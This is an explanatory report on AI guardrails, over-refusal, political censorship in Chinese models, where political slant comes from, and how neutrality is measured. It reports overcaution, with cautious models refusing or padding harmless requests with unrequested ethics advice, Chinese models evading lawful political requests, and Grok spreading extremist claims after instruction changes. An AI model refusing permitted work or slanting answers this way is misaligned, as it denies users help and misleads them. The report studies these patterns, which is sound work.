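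All these figures come from Anthropic, and they are reductions, so they don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. An outside test of a different kind of request gives actual rates. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims that outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran were spreading. It also tested the same requests with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. Claude Sonnet 5 promoted only 10% of the state-linked claims, but it wrote satisfactory posts for just 72% of the harmless facts. GPT-5.6 Sol promoted 44% of the claims and 95% of the facts. Ministral 14B, a small French model, promoted 91% and 96%, so it hardly distinguished between them.

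Sonnet 5 did not refuse all of the 28% of harmless requests on which it fell short, because the scoring also counts posts that water down the fact. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, lost points for adding unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. Such advice is less of a problem for a user than a refusal, but it still means that part of a cautious model's good record on propaganda can come from avoiding political posts in general.

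### Why a rare danger causes many false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 legitimate requests, or 101 for every harmful one it blocks.

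If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then

legitimate requests blocked per harmful request blocked = f × (1 − p) / (c × p)

With c at 99%, the results are:

| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
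| 10% | 1,010 | 101 | 10 |
| 1% | 101 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Catching more harmful requests barely lowers the ratio of wrongful blocks to harmful requests caught. Catching all of them would lower it from 101 to 100, whereas cutting wrongful blocks tenfold would lower it to about 10. This is why developers put so much work into exempting harmless uses. The ratio also falls if the filter examines only a field where a larger share of requests is harmful.

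Long tasks make false alarms more noticeable. If a model works through 50 steps, and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping each one, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice the errors are not independent, because someone who works on viruses will keep using the words that set off the filter, while most users will never notice it.

Blocking 100 harmless requests for every harmful one can still be worthwhile if the rare harm is catastrophic and each false alarm does little damage. Anthropic makes essentially this argument about biological weapons. But blocking many of the harmful requests prevents no harm, because the person lacked the skill to use the answer or could have found it elsewhere. The benefit of a filter therefore depends on how much the model adds to what people could already do, and a strict filter is easier to justify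 for a model that adds a great deal than for one that mostly repeats textbooks.

How much a false alarm hurts the user depends on what they receive instead. A fallback to a weaker model is better than a refusal, but it can cancel the stronger model's advantage. When Anthropic ran the scientific research test on the earlier models, Fable 5 scored 24.7% with its safeguards on, and the less capable Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a scientist who chose Fable 5 for this kind of work may have gained nothing from it.

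### Political subjects in Chinese models

Political guardrails use the same techniques for a different purpose. According to Liu and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Such broad categories encourage caution, because a company risks punishment if it lets through a forbidden answer, while blocking a permitted one usually just makes its model less useful. Anthropic faces a similar imbalance in biology and also blocks some harmless requests, though it chose for itself how wide a margin to leave.

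Qiu and colleagues audited DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organization that archives articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. R1 showed its reasoning, so they could compare it with the final answer. The system blocked only 12 topics outright, four with an error message and eight with an empty reply. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the Capitol riot. Topics involving the law, politics and history were the most affected, while those on technology and the environment were unaffected.

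Counting only the outright blocks would therefore have missed most of the withholding. But the 72 answers mostly changed the subject, which an attentive user would notice. The key words came from the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows that the model understood the question but does not show that it suppressed particular facts it had learned.

To look for subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its replies as the expected answers. R1's answers contained words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" less often than V3's replies did. On broad social topics, R1's answers more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The audit firmly establishes that R1 evaded some topics, but it is weaker evidence that R1 removed particular facts from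 answers that otherwise looked complete. The words R1 used less often also included "objective", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which V3 might use if it was reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing instead of answering the original question.

### Changing only the country

A high refusal rate may reflect caution rather than political censorship, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a model treats the same request differently when it concerns China. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. This made 216 prompts in all. The September 2026 study covered ten models, and the table shows how often they refused in English.

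| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from US developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between two versions of the same request. The Chinese model Kimi, for example, supplied a practical plan for a petition in Canada, but declined when the petition was in China and directed the user to official channels. The US models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though much less often than the Chinese models did. They may have refused because an organizer would face danger there, but the study did not test this.

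The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organize people, against 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticize it without organizing anyone. Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but act against posts that could lead to collective action. A government can learn about corruption and failed policies from criticism, so it has a reason to allow some of it. The models' guardrails are less selective than the censors, since they refuse about two in five purely critical requests, well beyond what preventing protests would require.

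The models can recognize the difference between criticism and mobilization. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labeled criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because they fear penalties, that general safety training may have spread to political subjects, or that the training text, including state media, may have shaped the models. The experiment can't separate these causes or prove that regulation was responsible.

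It also gives little support to the claim that Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general. When the researchers compared harmful political requests with equally severe nonpolitical ones, the Chinese models' extra strictness on political requests was 18.4 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the more permissive US models. The convincing result is that each model's behavior changes when the country changes.

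How the Chinese models withheld help depended on the language. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers deflected the request by pointing to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. Outright refusals were also less tied to China than in English, with the gap falling from 62 points to about 20. Deflections accounted for only part of that fall. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore make the models look more open to their Chinese-speaking users than they are.

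### Accurate statements and false ones

Withholding true statements matters more to someone looking for facts than withholding false ones. Quelle and colleagues ran a second comparison with 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often in July 2026 each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

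| Model (developer's country) | Uncontroversial facts | Accurate claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (US) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 (US) | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by 18 points, so some reluctance probably comes from the contentious subject matter. The declines for DeepSeek and Kimi were three to four times as large. GLM 5.2 also comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai, but it treated the two sets of claims almost alike. The researchers reached all the models through programming interfaces, and the companies' public apps may be stricter.

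Several guardrails can also combine, as they did with Kimi K3. A filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. The model wrote acceptable posts for about 48 of the remaining 145, so it must have declined or softened nearly 100 itself.

Refusals can also leave falsehoods uncorrected. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report an August audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favorable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. These refusals count toward the 53%, so it is not the rate at which the chatbots repeated propaganda. But when a reader asks whether a false claim is true, a refusal still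 leaves the claim uncorrected. Answering more often doesn't necessarily fix this, since Western chatbots refused less in 2025 than in 2024 and repeated more falsehoods.

Businesses outside China are increasingly adopting Chinese models because they are cheap. If a restriction is in a model's parameters, it is in every copy, including those that other companies build into their products. Someone who asks such a product about a protest in Beijing may get an evasive answer without knowing which company trained the model, or that another country's rules may have influenced the answer.

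## Where does political slant in the answers come from?

A language model's political slant, meaning a tendency to favor one side of a political question, can come from its pretraining text, its post-training, or instructions from its owner or operator. If the pretraining text is responsible, changing it while keeping everything else the same should change the answers. If post-training is responsible, the finished model should show more slant than the pretrained one. Instructions act on a model that is already trained, so their effect should start soon after the operator changes the system prompt and stop when the operator changes it back.

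Outsiders usually can't run the first two tests on commercial models, because developers rarely publish their training text or intermediate versions. Comparing models from different countries doesn't solve the problem. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the choice of training text, the languages the model supports and the moderation rules all at once. Researchers therefore combine experiments on small open models with indirect evidence from large ones.

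### Text that governments control

The most thorough study of training text is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that a government that controls its country's media also influences foreign AI models, without regulating them and perhaps without meaning to, because its writing appears widely in the web pages that developers collect. Five of their six studies concern China.

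Researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models, for copies of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on which one. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copies.

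Commercial developers don't reveal whether they train on the same pages, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorized any of the state material. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially distinctive of it, gave five commercial models the first half of each, and counted near-copies of the second half. In January 2025, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore probably included the material. But the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize, so the rates don't measure how much state media the models had absorbed. A model can also reproduce a slogan without favoring the government in its other answers.

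Only one of the six studies changed the training text itself. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents of a single kind:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- ordinary Chinese web pages with no detected state text

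Every version then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the government than the answer of a version without the extra Chinese text. For the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the answers in Chinese were more favorable. The other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and the ordinary web pages also made the answers somewhat more favorable. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version without the extra text and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

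This is good evidence that state-scripted text can cause a slant, because the versions differed only in the text they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect is in commercial models. The scripted articles were the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and the text that comes last tends to influence a model most. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens.

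### The language of the question

The experiment also changed answers in other languages, most strongly in those whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese. The effect was large in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. If commercial models learned from the same kind of material, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

To test this, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages in November 2023. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which question had been in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

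A larger test in spring 2024 used language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Asking in Chinese also made several models more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but it did not clearly make the models' answers about Britain or the United States more favorable.

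The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half were for text to use at school or work, so a slanted answer can reach readers who never used the model.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. In early 2025, the researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer favored its government more than the English answer did. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar or the local-language answers were more critical.

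This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may praise the government online out of conviction or fear, without copying any official article. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The trend appeared for questions about the country itself but not for questions about the United States or China, and it remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. But a developer may do less post-training in smaller languages, which would leave more of the original text's slant in place. Comparing languages therefore can't completely separate the effects of text and post-training.

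State media can make up a much larger share of the available text in a small language than in Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that they account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer building a model for such a language has little other text to choose from.

### The retest on newer models

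The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on models that were current in spring 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. All nine still described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, lower press freedom was associated with more favorable answers in the local language, with a correlation of −0.89, according to Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors. A correlation of −1 would mean that the countries fell exactly on a straight line, so the figure measures how consistent the pattern is, not how much the answers differ.

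DeepSeek V4 Pro had an unusually small gap between languages. The judges rated its Chinese answers as more favorable to the government in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. When the researchers compared models within the same language, V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favorable answer about China were about 40 times the average model's. Its training text, its post-training and China's rules on political content could all contribute, and the test can't separate their effects.

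The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases. *Memorization Evidence* explains that only the newer models were told to continue the text without commentary, so some of the increase may come from that instruction. The retest also left out questions that a model refused to answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the comparison across countries, and those may well have been the most sensitive ones.

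### Before and after post-training

Research on political slant in Western models mostly concerns left and right. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that generally find a mild to strong left lean on polarized subjects, although some find that it varies by topic. Studies disagree about whether the lean exists before post-training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 research in which pretrained models tended to lean right and moved left after post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) tested models' US policy recommendations and found that pretrained models already leaned left, though usually less than chatbots did. Both results suggest that post-training moves models leftward.

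Flaws in the tests could produce part of this shift. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, and *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that the pretrained version of an OLMo model answered "no" all 1,222 times. On a questionnaire made up mostly of left-wing proposals, such a model would look right-wing. A pretrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so it barely distinguished between questions. After post-training, the average was 50% and the standard deviation 41 points. A pretrained model can therefore look moderate because it hardly responds to the question, and post-training may reveal a lean that the pretraining text had already created.

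Examining the training data avoids some of these problems. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of English documents from the data behind three open models:

| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
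| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference data | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contained less political material, but that material was more one-sided. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

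The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, using many wordings. Olmo 3 took the same general positions at every stage of training, such as supporting a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and only their strength changed. Across eight policy areas, its positions closely matched those in its training data, with a correlation of about 0.91 after pretraining and 0.96 after training on example answers.

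These results suggest, but do not establish, that pretraining sets the direction of a model's political slant and post-training strengthens it. The correlations cover only eight policy areas, and the four pretraining collections are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match any of them. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown an association, not that changing the data would change the model.

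In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the post-training data. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and wrote 25 versions of each question they used for training. They then post-trained three pretrained models on 11 mixtures of answers, ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They did the same for groups that differed in education and religion.

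The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers. If 70% of those answers were Democratic, for example, a model would typically side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions it had trained on. The models also moved toward the majority side on questions they had not trained on, though less strongly. Letting a model reason before answering kept its answers closer to the training mixture. Training that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least.

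More training on a balanced set of example answers brought every tested model back to about an even split, but direct preference optimization on balanced data left their political slant nearly unchanged. A developer who uses direct preference optimization might therefore need data that favors the other side.

About 86% of the political documents in Olmo 3's example answers leaned left, so the experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues suggests that these documents would push the model leftward. It can't show how far, because they trained only on opinion questions, while political documents made up less than 3% of Olmo 3's example answers.

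Slant can also spread when one model learns from another. In the same experiment, student models picked up their teacher's political preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A company that trains its model on another model's example answers could therefore give it a political slant without choosing any political material, and searching the training data for political documents would not reveal the cause.

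### Why rewarding truth favored the left

Raters' own views are an obvious possible cause of the leftward shift. If the people who compare answers mostly lean left, preference training will reward answers they agree with. Fulay and colleagues examined three publicly available reward models and found that all three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics.

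"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" tested whether the left-leaning slant of reward models came from subjective human preferences by training models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The study used four datasets: everyday facts, science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, and questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. It trained models of three sizes on each dataset, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually showed a larger gap. Human raters' political preferences can't directly explain this result, because the training rewarded factual accuracy instead of approval.

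The factual data could still have contained political content. The researchers found it in about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether writing style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model might learn to penalize the word. A simple model that could use only three-word sequences showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, so style may explain that result. On the other sets, the simple model showed no consistent pattern.

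The slant may come from the political statements themselves. GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual or more agreeable. The models trained on facts scored left-leaning statements higher on labor unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning ones higher on taxes and the death penalty. The claim that left-wing positions are truer would not explain the result on taxes. Scoring a statement such as "taxes should be lower" for truth is also questionable, because it expresses a value as well as any factual claim behind it.

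More recent research supports another explanation, that reward models inherit values from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based ones gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models.

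Christian and colleagues show that post-training can give a model values that come from the reward model's pretraining. If we compared the model before and after preference training, such a change would appear to come from post-training, even if it originally came from the reward model's pretraining text. Their study did not test for left or right political slant, so it does not replicate Fulay's result.

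### Changes to Grok's instructions

Two episodes in 2025 show how quickly instructions can change a model's political answers. Both involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X. For several hours on May 14, Grok replied to unrelated posts by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the persecution of white people. One of those posts asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

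In a statement quoted there, xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". IT-Online reported that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the public could review every change. Grok had also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

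The second episode began over the July 4 weekend, when xAI updated Grok's published prompt to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

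xAI later blamed a different set of instructions. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally brought back outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, they described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the update led it to draw on users' posts even when these contained extremist views. xAI said that it had removed the old code and redesigned the system, and it published the new system prompt. If its account is correct, the prompt it had published before the episode was not a complete record of Grok's instructions, so readers could not have found the cause there.

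In both cases the behavior started abruptly and stopped within about a day, as one would expect if instructions caused it. But the July instructions did not mention Hitler, so that material must have come from Grok's training text or from posts on X. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. But on July 12, after several hours of trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and hoped that a newly trained model would do better. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his post.

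An owner's instructions can have a longer-lasting effect when a model writes reference material. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Removing a slanted instruction stops it from affecting a chatbot's later answers, but any encyclopedia articles it has already slanted stay online until someone corrects them. Other developers may also train on those articles, and their models could then learn the slant without receiving the instruction.

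## Can an answer be politically neutral, and how is that measured?

An answer can be neutral in one sense and slanted in another, because people mean different things by neutrality. Researchers and developers use four main definitions:

- Mirrored treatment: the model handles matching requests from opposite political sides in the same way.
- Two-sided approval: people on both sides of an issue approve of the answer, as much as possible and about equally.
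- Editorial standards: the answer follows written rules, like those of a news organization, that depend on the kind of question.
- Weight of evidence: the answer reports what the evidence supports, even when that favors one side.

Two questions show how these definitions differ. The first, whether human activities cause climate change, is factual but politically charged, and the second, whether abortion should be legal, is about values.

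| Definition | Do human activities cause climate change? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored treatment | Judge the evidence as strictly as for a claim that the other side dislikes | Help equally with arguments for and against |
| Two-sided approval | Find an answer that both believers and doubters rate highly | Present both sides in a form that both accept |
| Editorial standards | Answer directly, without treating weak evidence as equal to strong | Describe the main positions without steering the user |
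| Weight of evidence | Yes | Report what is known about the effects of a ban, which can't settle the moral question |

The evidence that human activities are warming the climate is overwhelming, so an answer that plainly says they are is neutral by every definition except perhaps two-sided approval. People who reject the finding may dislike that answer, and a vaguer one might get more balanced ratings. The weight-of-evidence definition falls short on abortion, because research can show how a ban affects women's health but not how much moral weight a fetus has.

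Requests for one-sided writing cause another conflict. Suppose one user wants an essay arguing that humans cause climate change and another wants one arguing that they don't. A model that treats mirrored requests equally would help with both, while a model that follows the weight of evidence would help with the first and correct or decline the second.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

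Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral, although developers can approximate neutrality. They give several philosophical reasons:

- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favors views that share them.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also a political position.
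- Staying silent favors whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.

Their technical reasons are that training text and human raters have political leanings, and that a model chooses its words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

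These arguments are stronger against some definitions of neutrality than others. If moderate views are themselves a political position, a model can't become neutral by aiming for the center, but mirrored treatment doesn't require a center. Random variation can still give one person a slanted answer, but a test with thousands of answers can detect whether the model leans overall.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the reply that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. For example, a developer could admit that its rules depend on tolerance without justifying them by claiming that one way of life is best. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, aims and effects. Rawls considered neutral effects impossible, and they may not be desirable either. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026)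 point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a model that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost:

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
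| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence the reader |
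| Uniform neutrality | The model answers every user alike and treats comparable subjects alike | The answers ignore personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own politics | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Some of the models may spread misinformation |

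A chatbot that remembers past conversations may move from uniform neutrality toward reflective neutrality without anyone deciding that it should. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton research center CITP, audits typically ignore such personalization. A model could therefore pass an audit conducted from a new account and still give a Democrat and a Republican different answers.

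Fisher and colleagues tested several models and found that GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of these and avoided another 16.7%. Presenting several views suits a question about abortion, but it can make basic rights look open to debate. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and its labels matched human judgments only 75% of the time in a small sample.

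### Problems with political quizzes

Many earlier studies gave models a political quiz or an opinion survey and placed the results on a left–right scale. Critics object that most of these tests are multiple choice, while users ask open-ended questions. A quiz can also measure a habit of answering a certain way instead of a political view, as with the pretrained OLMo model that answered "no" every time. Even a reliable quiz has no obviously neutral score, because its designers decide where the center is. Stray and colleagues note that matching public opinion isn't the same as being neutral either.

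Newer studies examine what models write, but their findings don't always agree. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. The six models favored no party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, although Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. OpenAI's GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral, balanced texts.

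*The Washington Post* used American questions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. In June, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

The two studies used different tasks and scored them differently. Chalmers researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions, while the *Post* looked at which side's arguments appeared. The political center also differs between Sweden and the United States, which illustrates Fisher and colleagues' point that the center is itself a position.

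### Asking people on both sides

Political slant can also be measured by asking the public. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

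An answer with no perceived slant can still be useless, as a refusal is, so Stray and colleagues measured approval as well as balance. They chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and adapted ten Reddit posts on each into prompts ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which contained a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

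The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans, who gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each issue. The approval score measures agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), so 0.75 means "agree".

Equal approval isn't enough under their definition, because both sides might dislike an answer equally. They first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without losing approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, then

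most neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

If the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favor each side, exactly one point on it has equal approval from both sides. Moving along the frontier raises one side's approval only by lowering the other's, so the two scores can cross only once. In practice, the researchers could choose only among the answers they had tested.

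| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
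| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Grok's usual answers show why the frontier matters. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both sides liked the balanced answers more.

People also rated balanced answers almost as highly as answers that argued their own side: just under 0.7 compared with about 0.75, a drop of about 8%. When asked whether the answer was fair, they rated balanced answers lower by 2% or less. A developer might therefore be able to offer balanced answers without driving partisan users away. However, the drop reached 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on defunding the police. Some participants disliked seeing the other side's arguments at all. One wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

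Participants rated single answers to other people's questions, so the study doesn't show which model they would choose for everyday use. It also leaves out mainly factual questions like the one about climate change. Stray and colleagues expect their method to encourage accuracy on those questions too, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They haven't tested this, and it seems doubtful when one side's main objection is to an accurate statement.

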